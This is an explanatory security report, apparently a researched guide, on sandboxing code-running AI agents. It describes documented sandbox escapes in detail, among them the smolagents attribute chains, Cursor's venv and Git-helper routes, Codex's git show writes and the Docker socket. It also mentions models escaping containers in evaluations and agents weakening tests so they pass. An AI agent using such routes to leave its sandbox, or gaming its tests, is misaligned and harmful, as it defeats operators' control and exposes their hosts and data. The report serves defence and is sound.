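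A command can also leave the sandbox. If it fails there, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In auto mode the decision falls to the classifier, which lets some dangerous actions through. A rule that permits every `curl` command, for example, also permits the repeat outside the sandbox without asking. And if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox at all. These settings close those gaps:

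```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

Other settings can also weaken the sandbox. `excludedCommands` lists commands that always run outside it. If the list includes Python, Claude can write a script and run it with the user's full access. A downloaded project's settings file can add commands to this list unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory or the user has started Claude Code with an equivalent option. Access to Docker's control socket (the connection programs use to send Docker instructions) effectively gives a command control of the host.

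#### Codex

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. It can edit files and run commands in the project without asking, but it needs approval to write elsewhere or use the network. The option `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. The setting `network_access = true` is a less obvious risk because it allows connections to any destination unless the user also turns on a separate feature that restricts them to listed domains. In its own work, OpenAI doesn't give Codex open-ended network access, and its staff need approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

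Codex's sandbox may not start inside a container, because the container can block kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI suggests turning off the sandbox and relying on the container for isolation. It warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including the credentials for Codex.

#### Hosted interpreters

Hosted interpreters run code on the provider's machines, so the code can't reach the user's files unless the user uploads them. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container with no internet access, where code can use only the libraries already installed, so an agent can't download a package with an invented name. OpenAI's hosted shell and Oracle's equivalent also have no outgoing network access by default. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a tool that runs Python in a virtual machine with 1 GB of memory by default and discards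 the data after 20 minutes without use.

Unlike the hosted shell, OpenAI's Agents API lets its hosted sandboxes connect to any destination unless the developer chooses otherwise or uses a template with stricter rules. A developer who moves an application from the hosted shell to this service could therefore remove its egress control without changing any network settings.

Developers can also weaken the separation between users by reusing a container. Anthropic and OpenAI both let an application do this by passing the container's identifier, and OpenAI's container keeps its files until it expires. If an application uses one container for two customers, code running for one can read the other's files.

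### What no sandbox prevents

A sandbox can't prevent misuse of the data and permissions that the operator puts inside it. The script in the sales example has to read the orders to add up the revenue, so a planted instruction can still make it report the wrong total, or make an agent with an email tool send the orders out. Neither attack requires breaking out of the sandbox, though researchers have also broken out of several.

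The code a coding agent writes is meant to be used outside the sandbox, so any malicious line in it will run with the developer's permissions once the developer starts the program on an ordinary machine.

The operator can reduce the harm by giving the agent fewer permissions and less data. Cowork can give Claude read-only access to a folder, or let it write files there but not delete them. For the sales report, the operator could remove customers' personal details from the spreadsheet before the agent receives it.

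Isolation also protects outsiders only as much as its network rules do, as AISI found when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled.

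## How do sandboxes fail?

Most documented escapes from coding agents' sandboxes happened because a program outside the sandbox trusted a file the agent had written, or because the sandboxed code could reach a powerful service. Attackers rarely had to break the operating system's isolation. Restricted interpreters have a worse record, since researchers have repeatedly broken out of them directly.

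### Interpreters inside the application

smolagents is Hugging Face's framework for agents that act by writing Python. Its local executor runs that Python inside the application's own process, with limits on imports and built-in functions. NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes a flaw in version 1.14.0 that let an attacker start from modules and functions the executor permitted and go on to run any code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. OSV's *smolagents has Sandbox Escape Vulnerability in the local_python_executor.py Module* (2026) rates the flaw 9.9 out of 10 for severity.

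An allowlist of names is weak protection here because a permitted object can hold a reference to a forbidden one. A few lines of ordinary Python show how:

```python
import os

def greet(name):
    return "Hello, " + name

greet.__globals__["os"]    # the operating-system module
```

An attacker can use a Jinja template to follow the same link from a function to its module's global names. A developer who gives `greet` to restricted code as a tool also gives that code a path to the operating-system module. The interpreter has to block this path and every similar one, including the links between types that let code bypass PALChain's blocklist.

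JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) describes another flaw that Hugging Face missed, CVE-2025-9959, which Natan Nehorai found in the executor's checks on Python's internal attributes. Nehorai's test allowed no extra imports and supplied no tools. The test code defined a function that did nothing, then followed links from it to a class that starts other programs. Smolagents 1.21.0 fixed the flaw.

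Before the first flaw became public, Hugging Face had warned developers that the only way to run model-written code safely is to isolate it from the local machine. Its current reference page, *Python code executors*, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and recommends a remote executor for untrusted code.

A remote executor has to send its results back to the application, which can create another way for code to escape the sandbox. If the application rebuilds those results with pickle, code in the sandbox can choose what runs on the host. smolagents therefore accepts only JSON by default, and a developer who turns on `allow_pickle` removes that protection.

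JavaScript has the same weakness as Python. Code can go from an object to its constructor, and from there to a function that turns text into code. If an application passes one of its own objects into a sandbox, that function may run code with the application's access. Sandboxes built on Pyodide have to control these links between objects in both languages. Terrarium, a Pyodide-based sandbox from the AI company Cohere, had an escape flaw in 2026 (CVE-2026-5752) with a severity of 9.3.

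### What Pillar found in four coding agents

The security company Pillar spent several months looking for sandbox escapes in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published on 20 July, reports seven findings. Pillar sells monitoring for developers' computers, so it has an interest in showing that sandboxes aren't enough, but public vulnerability records confirm several of its findings in Cursor.

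| Product | What let the agent out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension ran a program the agent had replaced | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | The Git extension used settings the agent had written | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks the agent had written ran without approval | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker | Cursor fixed it in 3.0.0; OpenAI classed it as informational; the Gemini CLI team said its documentation covers the risk |
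| Codex | A Git command that needed no approval could write files | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | The sandbox permitted anything its rules didn't forbid | Google lowered its priority |
| Antigravity | The agent could write a task that the editor later ran | Google lowered its priority |

Pillar's overview marks the Docker finding as fixed, but its detailed post describes a fix only from Cursor. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and judged the flaws hard to exploit. Google then moved on, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

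Pillar doesn't report how often the models followed planted instructions, and many of its demonstrations gave the agent the instructions directly. The findings therefore show what happens once a model complies, which is the situation a sandbox is meant for.

### Programs outside that run files from inside

A sandbox normally lets a coding agent write to the project folder and very little else. This protects the host only if nothing outside the sandbox runs what the agent writes there.

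Cursor's Python extension is the clearest example. Many Python projects have a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own Python program and packages. The extension searches for these folders and runs the Python program in each to learn its version. It does this outside the sandbox, as Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, explains:

1. A planted instruction leads the agent to replace the project's Python program with a script. The sandbox permits this because the file is inside the project.
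2. The extension searches for virtual environments, for example when the developer opens or reloads the project.
3. The extension runs the script, expecting Python to report its version.
4. The script carries out the attacker's command with the developer's permissions. It then starts the real Python, so the extension gets a normal answer.

Lutra Security's *Sandbox escape via tampered Python virtual environments* (2026) lists the Cursor flaw as CVE-2026-73217, with a severity of 7.7. The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it, so Cursor could not have fixed the flaw by blocking writes to folders with the usual names. Lisichkin triggered it from folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`. The post suggests either turning off the automatic search or preventing sandboxed code from changing the files that make up an environment.

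Cursor's sandbox mistakenly relied on names to protect Git settings. It blocked writes to `.git/config`, where a project's Git settings are normally stored, but Git also lets a project keep them in a folder with any other name. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes how an agent could create such a repository and specify in its settings a helper program that Git runs to find changed files quickly. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and checked its status from outside the sandbox, which started the helper there.

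Cursor did not fix an earlier escape through its Git settings, which Intruder lists with a severity of 9.9, until version 2.5. A more general fix is for the editor to override the helper setting whenever it runs Git on an unfamiliar repository. Grith tested the override against GitSpawn, the set of related flaws published in September 2026. The override stopped the attack, but a protection that Git introduced in 2022 did not.

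The third Cursor flaw came from its support for hooks written for Claude Code, including a kind that runs whenever the agent finishes its turn. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that a sandboxed agent could write such a hook to `.claude/settings.local.json`, and Cursor would run its command outside the sandbox when the turn ended. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* confirms that Cursor required no dedicated approval for this before version 3.0.0. Cohen recommends running hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's other commands, which would protect the host regardless of which product's format the hook used.

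Antigravity's Secure Mode blocked the agent from writing several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not the file that defines tasks. Antigravity is built on VS Code, which can run a task automatically when a folder opens. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes planted text that ends by having the agent ask the user to restart the editor, which is easy to agree to. Lisichkin concludes that a better list of forbidden files would only postpone the next escape, and that the editor should stop automatically running settings an agent has written.

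### Gaps in the sandbox's rules

Codex had a list of commands that it ran outside the sandbox and without approval because they were supposed to be harmless. One was `git show`, which normally displays a saved change. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) found that its options could also write chosen text to a file. A misled agent could use this to change the project's Git settings so that the next `git diff` would start the attacker's program. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked for approval before running `curl`, a tool for transferring data, but ran the harmful `git show` without asking.

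The staff who first reviewed Fogel's report couldn't reproduce the attack because the model refused the instruction. Fogel argued that this didn't matter, since the same model might comply on another attempt and nothing else would then stop the command. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and released a fix on 4 February 2026, four weeks after the report. According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now inspects a Git command's arguments and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

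Codex had an earlier, different sandbox escape in September 2025. It determined where sandboxed commands could write from a working folder supplied by the model, so a misled model could change which locations were writable. The values that determine a sandbox's limits have to come from the user or the surrounding program.

The macOS sandbox in Antigravity 1.15.8 failed because its profile permitted every operation except those on a list. A profile can instead forbid everything except what the program needs. Lisichkin used an operation missing from Antigravity's list to make macOS start a program outside the sandbox (*Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, 2026). Apple had fixed a similar escape in 2023, but its fix relied on restrictions that Antigravity's profile didn't impose.

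The attack worked only with Secure Mode off, the terminal sandbox on and every command approved automatically. Secure Mode is on by default, which supports Google's view that the flaw is hard to exploit. But a developer might choose this combination because they believe the sandbox makes approval unnecessary.

### Access that the operator provides

*One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes escapes from the macOS sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, all of which used profiles that forbid everything by default. The escapes went through Docker Desktop, the usual program for running containers on a Mac. Docker runs outside the sandbox, so the sandboxed agent could use its control socket to start a container with special privileges and reach the user's home folder through it. The sandbox had nothing to block because the agent itself never wrote outside the project.

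The escape worked only if Docker Desktop was running and the agent had network access, because macOS counts connecting to the socket as a network operation. NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026) adds that Cursor was vulnerable only if the user had also installed the Dev Containers CLI. OpenAI paid Lisichkin for the report but declined to treat it as a default escape, because Codex's current permission rules block access to such sockets unless the user allows it. That is a fair description of the default, but a developer who turned on network access to install packages would hardly expect it to expose their whole home folder.

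AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents that addresses the same risk by allowing access to the socket only when the user requests it, and with a warning.

The operator can also give the code direct access to secrets. Of the nine attacks that Unit 42 ran against its CrewAI and AutoGen investment assistants, two used the code interpreter. In one, the container shared a host folder so that the agent and the interpreter could exchange files, and the folder also contained credentials. Unit 42 asked for the output in Base64 because many models will not print recognisable secrets. An operator can avoid the problem by sharing an empty folder made for the task, or by keeping temporary files in memory.

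The other was the theft of an access token from the cloud metadata service. Google's version of this service rejects any request without a particular header. That requirement can stop a web-reading tool that only accepts an address, but a code interpreter can add any header. In a later test, Unit 42 deployed a malicious agent on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for AI applications, and had it query the metadata service there too. Google has since changed the deployment process.

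A broad network allowlist causes a similar problem if a permitted site accepts uploads. The Cowork attack sent files out through Anthropic's own address and did not require a flaw in the virtual machine.

Attackers can sometimes do enough damage without leaving the sandbox. In Cursor's cloud service, a web page opened in the agent's browser could connect to an unprotected control service in the same container and run code there. Rapid7 reports that this exposed the session's files, credentials and GitHub access tokens. Stronger isolation between the container and the host would not have protected those tokens, because the attacker's code ran inside the container. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication for the control service.

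### Shared kernels and unpatched runtimes

Containers and operating-system rules both depend on the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can defeat them even if the operator configured everything correctly. The software that starts containers can also have flaws. Docker starts containers with a program called runc, and in January 2024 runc's maintainers fixed a flaw, CVE-2024-21626, that left a link to the host's files open. A malicious container could use it to start with its working folder on the host.

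Such flaws appear often enough that operators have to plan for them. runc had an earlier serious escape flaw in 2019 and three more in November 2025. The Linux kernel's maintainers have issued thousands of CVE numbers a year since 2024, but most kernel flaws can't be used to leave a container, and many affect features a particular machine doesn't use. Installing updates quickly matters more for agents than for most software in containers, because an agent with a shell can run a published exploit as soon as text planted by an attacker leads it to one.

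A capable model may also look for a way out of its sandbox without an outsider's help. In SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can break out of containers, models found four routes that its designers had not anticipated. One route used default login details to bypass the container. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their intended isolation and broke into Hugging Face.

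### What a stronger boundary would have changed

Lisichkin argues that any sandbox sharing the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents. A virtual machine would have contained several of these failures but would have made little difference to others.

| Failure | Would a virtual machine have protected the host? |
|---|---|
| smolagents' local executor | Yes, if the agent's code ran there and returned only plain data |
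| Flaws in runc or the host's kernel | Yes, barring a flaw in the virtual machine software |
| Antigravity's permissive macOS profile | Yes |
| Docker's control socket | Only if the operator kept the socket out |
| Project files run by the editor | Not if an editor on the host opened the same folder |
| Codex's `git show` | Not if the command ran outside, or Git on the host later used the changed settings |
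| Credentials in a shared folder | No |
| Cloud metadata service | No, because a virtual machine in the cloud can normally reach it |

Five of Pillar's seven findings depend on a program on the host using a file the agent wrote. Three of these involve Cursor's extensions and hooks, one involves Codex's Git settings, and one involves Antigravity's task. A developer who moves the agent into a virtual machine but shares the project folder with an editor on the laptop could still be open to most of them. To close this gap, the editor's extensions, Git and the project's own programs have to run inside the virtual machine too.

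The developer also has to be careful about which files they copy out of the sandbox. Copying only reviewed source files would remove the routes that Pillar used, as long as Git settings, hooks, editor settings and virtual environments are left behind.

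## How is published security guidance applied to an agent that runs code?

The main guidance documents recommend giving an agent few permissions, running its code in a sandbox, and having people keep logs and approve risky actions. They leave the operator to decide how strong the sandbox must be, what counts as risky, and how to handle an agent whose job is to run code.

### What the documents recommend

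For T11, OWASP recommends restricting agents' permission to generate code, running the code in a sandbox, monitoring it, and having a person review any code that would run with elevated privileges. A more detailed list in the same guide includes using containers with no access to sensitive resources or the wider network, limiting processor use, memory and system calls, and resetting or destroying the sandbox after every tool call.

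ASI05 comes with seven prevention guidelines, which Velida quotes in full. In short, they are:

1. Treat the model's output as untrusted, and validate and encode it.
2. Keep agents away from production systems, and run security tests on generated code before release.
3. Ban `eval` in production agents, and require safe interpreters and taint tracking for generated code.
4. Never run code as root, the Linux administrator account. Use containers with strict limits, block packages with known flaws, and restrict file access to a working folder where possible.
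5. Give each session its own environment and few permissions, and put checks between generating code and running it. If something breaks, refuse to run.
6. Require human approval for elevated runs, and keep the list of what may run automatically under version control.
7. Scan code before it runs, monitor it while it runs, and log both steps.

OWASP wrote its cheat sheet on secure coding with AI for developers who use coding agents. It recommends short-lived credentials for each task, limits on disk space and the number of processes, and a minimum age for new packages.

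Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) recommends never giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance* adds that organisations should introduce agents gradually and keep reassessing the threats.

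The three OWASP documents differ mainly in their details:

| | T11 and its detailed list | ASI05 | Cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where code runs | Isolated container | Sandboxed container, not as root | Container, restricted shell, virtual machine or temporary cloud workspace |
| Network | No access to the wider network | Strict limits | Blocked if the task doesn't need it |
| What a person approves | Code with elevated privileges | Elevated runs | Code before developers merge it, and sensitive actions by agents in automated builds |
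| How long an environment or credential lasts | Sandbox reset after each tool call | One environment per session | Credentials last for one task |

The larger disagreement is about whether to use an agent at all. The sales manager's spreadsheet may contain customers' personal details, so the agencies' advice could rule out an agent. The agencies also suggest considering lower-risk solutions for repetitive tasks, and a fixed script could add up revenue by region every month. An agent is easier to justify if managers ask varied questions that nobody could program in advance. The deployment below assumes that managers ask such questions and that the company accepts the remaining risk.

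### Inputs, sinks and privileges

The developer should start by listing what can influence the agent, where text can run as code, and what that code could reach.

**Inputs.** The model reads the manager's request and the spreadsheet, including its headings and the delivery notes that customers typed. It also reads whatever its scripts print, including error messages, which can quote the data. For example, if a script tries to convert a delivery note to a number, Python's error message repeats the note, so the note can reach the model even if the developer withheld that column.

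The Python interpreter is the obvious sink, and the web page that displays the result is another. If the agent returns a spreadsheet, the manager's spreadsheet program is a third, because it treats a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula, and some formulas can contact web addresses.

In the original design, the script had the privileges to read the company's cloud keys and connect to any address, but its task requires only reading the orders and returning a small table.

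The developer can now remove what the task doesn't need. Ordinary code converts the upload to a plain data file and drops the delivery notes unless the manager's question requires them. The model receives the column names, the data types and the company's list of regions. If a script fails, the model receives the error type and line number, but not the full message.

### What to do about the ban on eval

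Banning `eval` is easy for an agent like Velida's, which has only fixed tools, but the spreadsheet agent is meant to run code that a model has just written. Its developer could replace `eval` with a command that runs a Python script, which would satisfy the wording of the ban without making the code any safer.

The guidance is more useful when read to mean that generated code must never run inside the agent's own process, where it could reach the agent's memory and keys. The developer can do this with two separate programs. The writer produces scripts and holds the key for the model service, but has no interpreter. The runner executes those scripts without access to any keys.

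A short piece of fixed code between the model and the runner saves an exact copy of the script, rejects it if it is too large or isn't valid Python, and passes that copy to the runner. This code can also scan for obvious mistakes, such as a deletion, but it can't establish that the script is harmless, so the runner has to treat every script as hostile. Taint tracking adds little because the model wrote the whole script, so all of it is untrusted.

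Many questions don't need a script at all. The model could answer the manager's request by filling in a form:

```json
{"group_by": "region", "sum": "revenue"}
```

Prewritten code would check both column names and do the calculation. The developer could keep the interpreter for questions that don't fit the form, so there would be fewer scripts to contain.

### Choosing the sandbox and its limits

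OWASP advises using a sandbox, but the term covers boundaries of very different strength. The cheat sheet lists restricted shells alongside virtual machines, and ASI05's example of a suitable sandbox is mcp-run-python, which is built on Pyodide. A developer who runs generated code in smolagents' local executor could make a nearly accurate claim to an auditor that the code runs in a sandbox.

NVIDIA says text filters and restricted Python are rarely sufficient, and describes a Firecracker virtual machine as more robust but expensive to set up and run. It also suggests running the code in the user's browser, which protects the company's server. If the spreadsheet agent's script ran in the manager's browser, the developer would have to prevent it from accessing the manager's login session.

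The operator should therefore specify what an attacker would have to break and what the attacker would gain. Here, staff share one server, the orders are private and the sandbox contains no keys, so gVisor is a reasonable choice. If the company ran scripts for many outside customers, separate virtual machines would be safer.

The runner could start each script with this command, where `runsc` is gVisor:

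```bash
docker run --name job-4821 --runtime=runsc --network=none \
  --read-only --tmpfs /tmp:size=50m --user=10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop=ALL --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --memory=1g --memory-swap=1g --cpus=1 --pids-limit=256 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/4821,dst=/in,readonly \
  report-python:1.4 python /in/script.py
```

The script can read one folder, which holds only the cleaned orders and the script itself. It can write up to 50 MB of temporary files and has no network access. It gets 1 GB of memory and one processor core. The runner stops the container from outside after 60 seconds, because a script can ignore a stop request from inside the container. Willison (2026) set similar restrictions when testing a sandbox for untrusted code: capped memory and processor time, no network and access only to chosen files.

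OWASP recommends limits on memory and processor use but doesn't suggest values, so operators have to use their judgement. Velida's chatbot gets a quarter of a processor core and 512 MB of memory, which might be too little for a large spreadsheet. An operator can measure what ordinary jobs use over a few weeks and set each limit somewhat above the highest legitimate use.

An operator can work through all seven guidelines and still leave gaps, as Velida's deployment shows. The container doesn't run as root and has resource limits, but Velida lists tighter network rules, a read-only file system and fewer Linux privileges as future improvements. Without tighter network rules, code that took over the container might be able to send out health data.

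The runner deletes the container after each script, as OWASP's T11 guidance recommends. It must then reload the orders for every follow-up question, which is quick for a spreadsheet. For a coding agent that spends ten minutes installing packages, one environment per session is more practical, but anything malicious in it then remains until the session ends.

Code that runs in isolation can still produce a wrong answer. For this report, fixed code can check that the result contains only known regions and that the figures add up to the total of the revenue column. This would catch missing revenue, but not revenue that a script moved from one region to another.

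### When a person has to approve

OWASP's rule that people should review code that runs with elevated privileges works only if such runs are rare. Suppose staff request 500 reports a day and each takes three scripts. Reviewing all 1,500 scripts at two minutes each would take 50 hours a day, and reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully.

OWASP lists this problem as a separate threat, T10, in which an attacker overwhelms the people who supervise agents. It recommends ranking requests by risk, approving low-risk ones automatically and limiting how many requests each reviewer receives. It also suggests giving reviewers short explanations written by AI, which is risky if the model writing them has the attacker's text in its input.

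The spreadsheet agent can use a simpler rule based on access:

- A script that stays within the standard limits runs without approval.
- If a job needs another file or more time, the file's owner or the system's administrator decides. The request states the extra access in fixed wording, such as "also read last year's prices", and doesn't include the agent's own explanation.
- The runner always refuses requests for network access or credentials. A developer who wants to allow them has to change the design.

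The standard limits should be in version control, so that changing them requires a code review. Velida applies the same principle to the chatbot's list of tools. The reviewer then judges whether a job should have a particular kind of access, which is easier than judging whether forty lines of Python are safe.

### Four tests

A person should write these tests, because an agent may weaken or delete a test to make it pass, as OWASP's cheat sheet warns.

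| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 1. Request revenue by region for a file with known totals. | The figures are correct, nobody has to approve anything, and the container is gone afterwards. |
| 2. Run a fixed script that tries to read a fake key stored on the host and contact a test server. | Both attempts fail, the test server receives nothing, and the operator gets an alert. |
| 3. Run one script that never ends and another that keeps requesting memory. | The runner stops the first after 60 seconds. The second fails at 1 GB. Other jobs continue normally. |
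| 4. Make gVisor unavailable and request an ordinary report. | No script runs, and the manager sees an error. The runner doesn't try again in an ordinary container. |

In test 4, the runner must fail safely by refusing to run code without gVisor. Losing a report for an hour is inconvenient, but silently continuing would remove the main protection while the runner still appeared to work. By default, Claude Code continues without its sandbox when the sandbox can't start.

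Test 2 leaves out the model because the model might ignore a planted note, and the test would then pass without showing whether the sandbox worked. The staff who first reviewed the `git show` flaw in Codex had this problem. The operator can also run planted notes through the whole system many times, but should record those results separately as a measure of the model's resistance to such notes.

The operator should repeat all four tests after any change to the model, the container image or gVisor.

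### What to log and what to look for

The log should let an investigator reconstruct a run. For each script, the runner can record who asked for it, the model's version, a hash of the input file, the full script, the container's settings, the processes it started and the result. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the model's version and output, with enough context to work out what happened. Velida's chatbot records the name of each tool it calls, which is informative when every tool has one narrow function, but the same log for the spreadsheet agent would show only that some code had run.

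The runner should send the log to a system that the agent can't change. The log will contain customers' data and possibly planted instructions, so the operator has to restrict access to it and, if another model reads it, treat it as untrusted text.

Searching for suspicious phrases is a weak method of detection. Velida suggests checking users' messages for phrases such as "ignore previous". The customer's note in the sales example needs no such phrase, because it presents the theft as a step for validating the figures. What the script does is a better guide:

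| Event | Why it is suspicious for this agent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An attempted connection or DNS lookup | The calculation doesn't need the network | Stop the job and investigate |
| A shell or other program starts | The calculation normally needs only Python | Stop the job and investigate |
| An attempt to read keys or system settings | The orders are in a different folder | Stop the job and investigate |
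| Many failed scripts in a few minutes | An attacker may be testing the limits, or the model may be stuck | Pause the job |
| The monitoring data stops arriving | Someone may have switched it off | Start no new jobs |

Python and its libraries open some system files in normal use, so the operator has to record a few ordinary runs before setting the third alert. Software on the host can detect little of what happens inside gVisor, so gVisor has to report most of these events.

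Attackers who use AI agents to break into networks leave similar signs. CISA issued an alert about them on 30 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) lists bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing connections among the warning signs.

These signals are much less useful for a coding agent, which starts programs and downloads packages all day. Fixed rules then produce too many alerts, so companies turn to AI for monitoring. The president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models being tested, because there is too much data for people to review (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). US agencies have warned companies against relying on AI monitors alone.

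### Responding to a suspected compromise

That warning comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for advanced AI. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say they may also suit organisations that deploy them.

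Their definition of an incident covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take, so it would exclude the theft in the sales example, where the agent followed instructions in a customer's note. Most of the practices still apply, since stopping an agent and preserving evidence are much the same in both cases.

For the spreadsheet agent, a response could proceed as follows:

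1. Stop new jobs and freeze the suspect container. Deleting it immediately would destroy evidence, including the temporary files, which exist only in memory.
2. Disable the agent's own account. Velida's chatbot has a separate identity for this purpose, so the operator can cut off its access without shutting down the rest of the application.
3. Copy the logs, the script and the container's files to a separate system.
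4. Revoke every credential that the code could have read. The sandbox should contain no keys, but if the code may have escaped, the operator should also replace those on the host.
5. Look for anything the code left behind, such as scheduled tasks, changed start-up files and new access tokens. In the attack that van Rees described, the attackers waited two months before using a token they had created.
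6. Delete the container. If it may have affected the host, rebuild the host from a trusted image as well. Put the new credentials only in the rebuilt system.
7. Check the cloud provider's records for any use of the old keys, and tell affected customers.
8. Add the attack to the tests and run them all before accepting new jobs.

The operator should rehearse revoking and replacing keys before an incident. Replacing a key can break other programs that use it, and people may delay revoking a stolen key if they don't know which programs those are.

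### Evidence that the guidance works

No published study appears to have compared organisations that follow this guidance with similar ones that don't, so nobody can say how much following it reduces compromise.

The guidance rests largely on expert judgement. OWASP (2025) describes the Top 10 as grounded in real attacks and mitigations. Real attacks are evidence that the threats exist, but not of how well each recommended measure stops them. When OWASP launched the list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced a partnership with LASR, a British AI security laboratory, to turn research into working controls. This suggests many of those controls still needed development.

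CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous US incidents in which attackers used AI agents, and recommends layered defences and minimal permissions. But the alert gives no details of individual incidents, so outsiders can't tell which measures had failed or were missing. It also concerns agents that attackers run, not agents that attackers have misled.

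Some measures have stronger evidence than others. Removing network access has a clear effect that an operator can test, as in test 2. Command allowlists and human approval have weaker support because both let many harmful actions through in researchers' tests. OWASP also suggests scoring risk in real time and granting access to tools only at the moment of use. Both suggestions are plausible, but OWASP gives no measurements of how much they help.

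An operator can collect some evidence about which controls matter for an agent against a given set of attacks. The operator gives the agent the same planted spreadsheets with one control switched off at a time, using fake keys and fake orders, and counts how often data gets out. The results would probably overstate the protection, because a real attacker would adapt to the controls.
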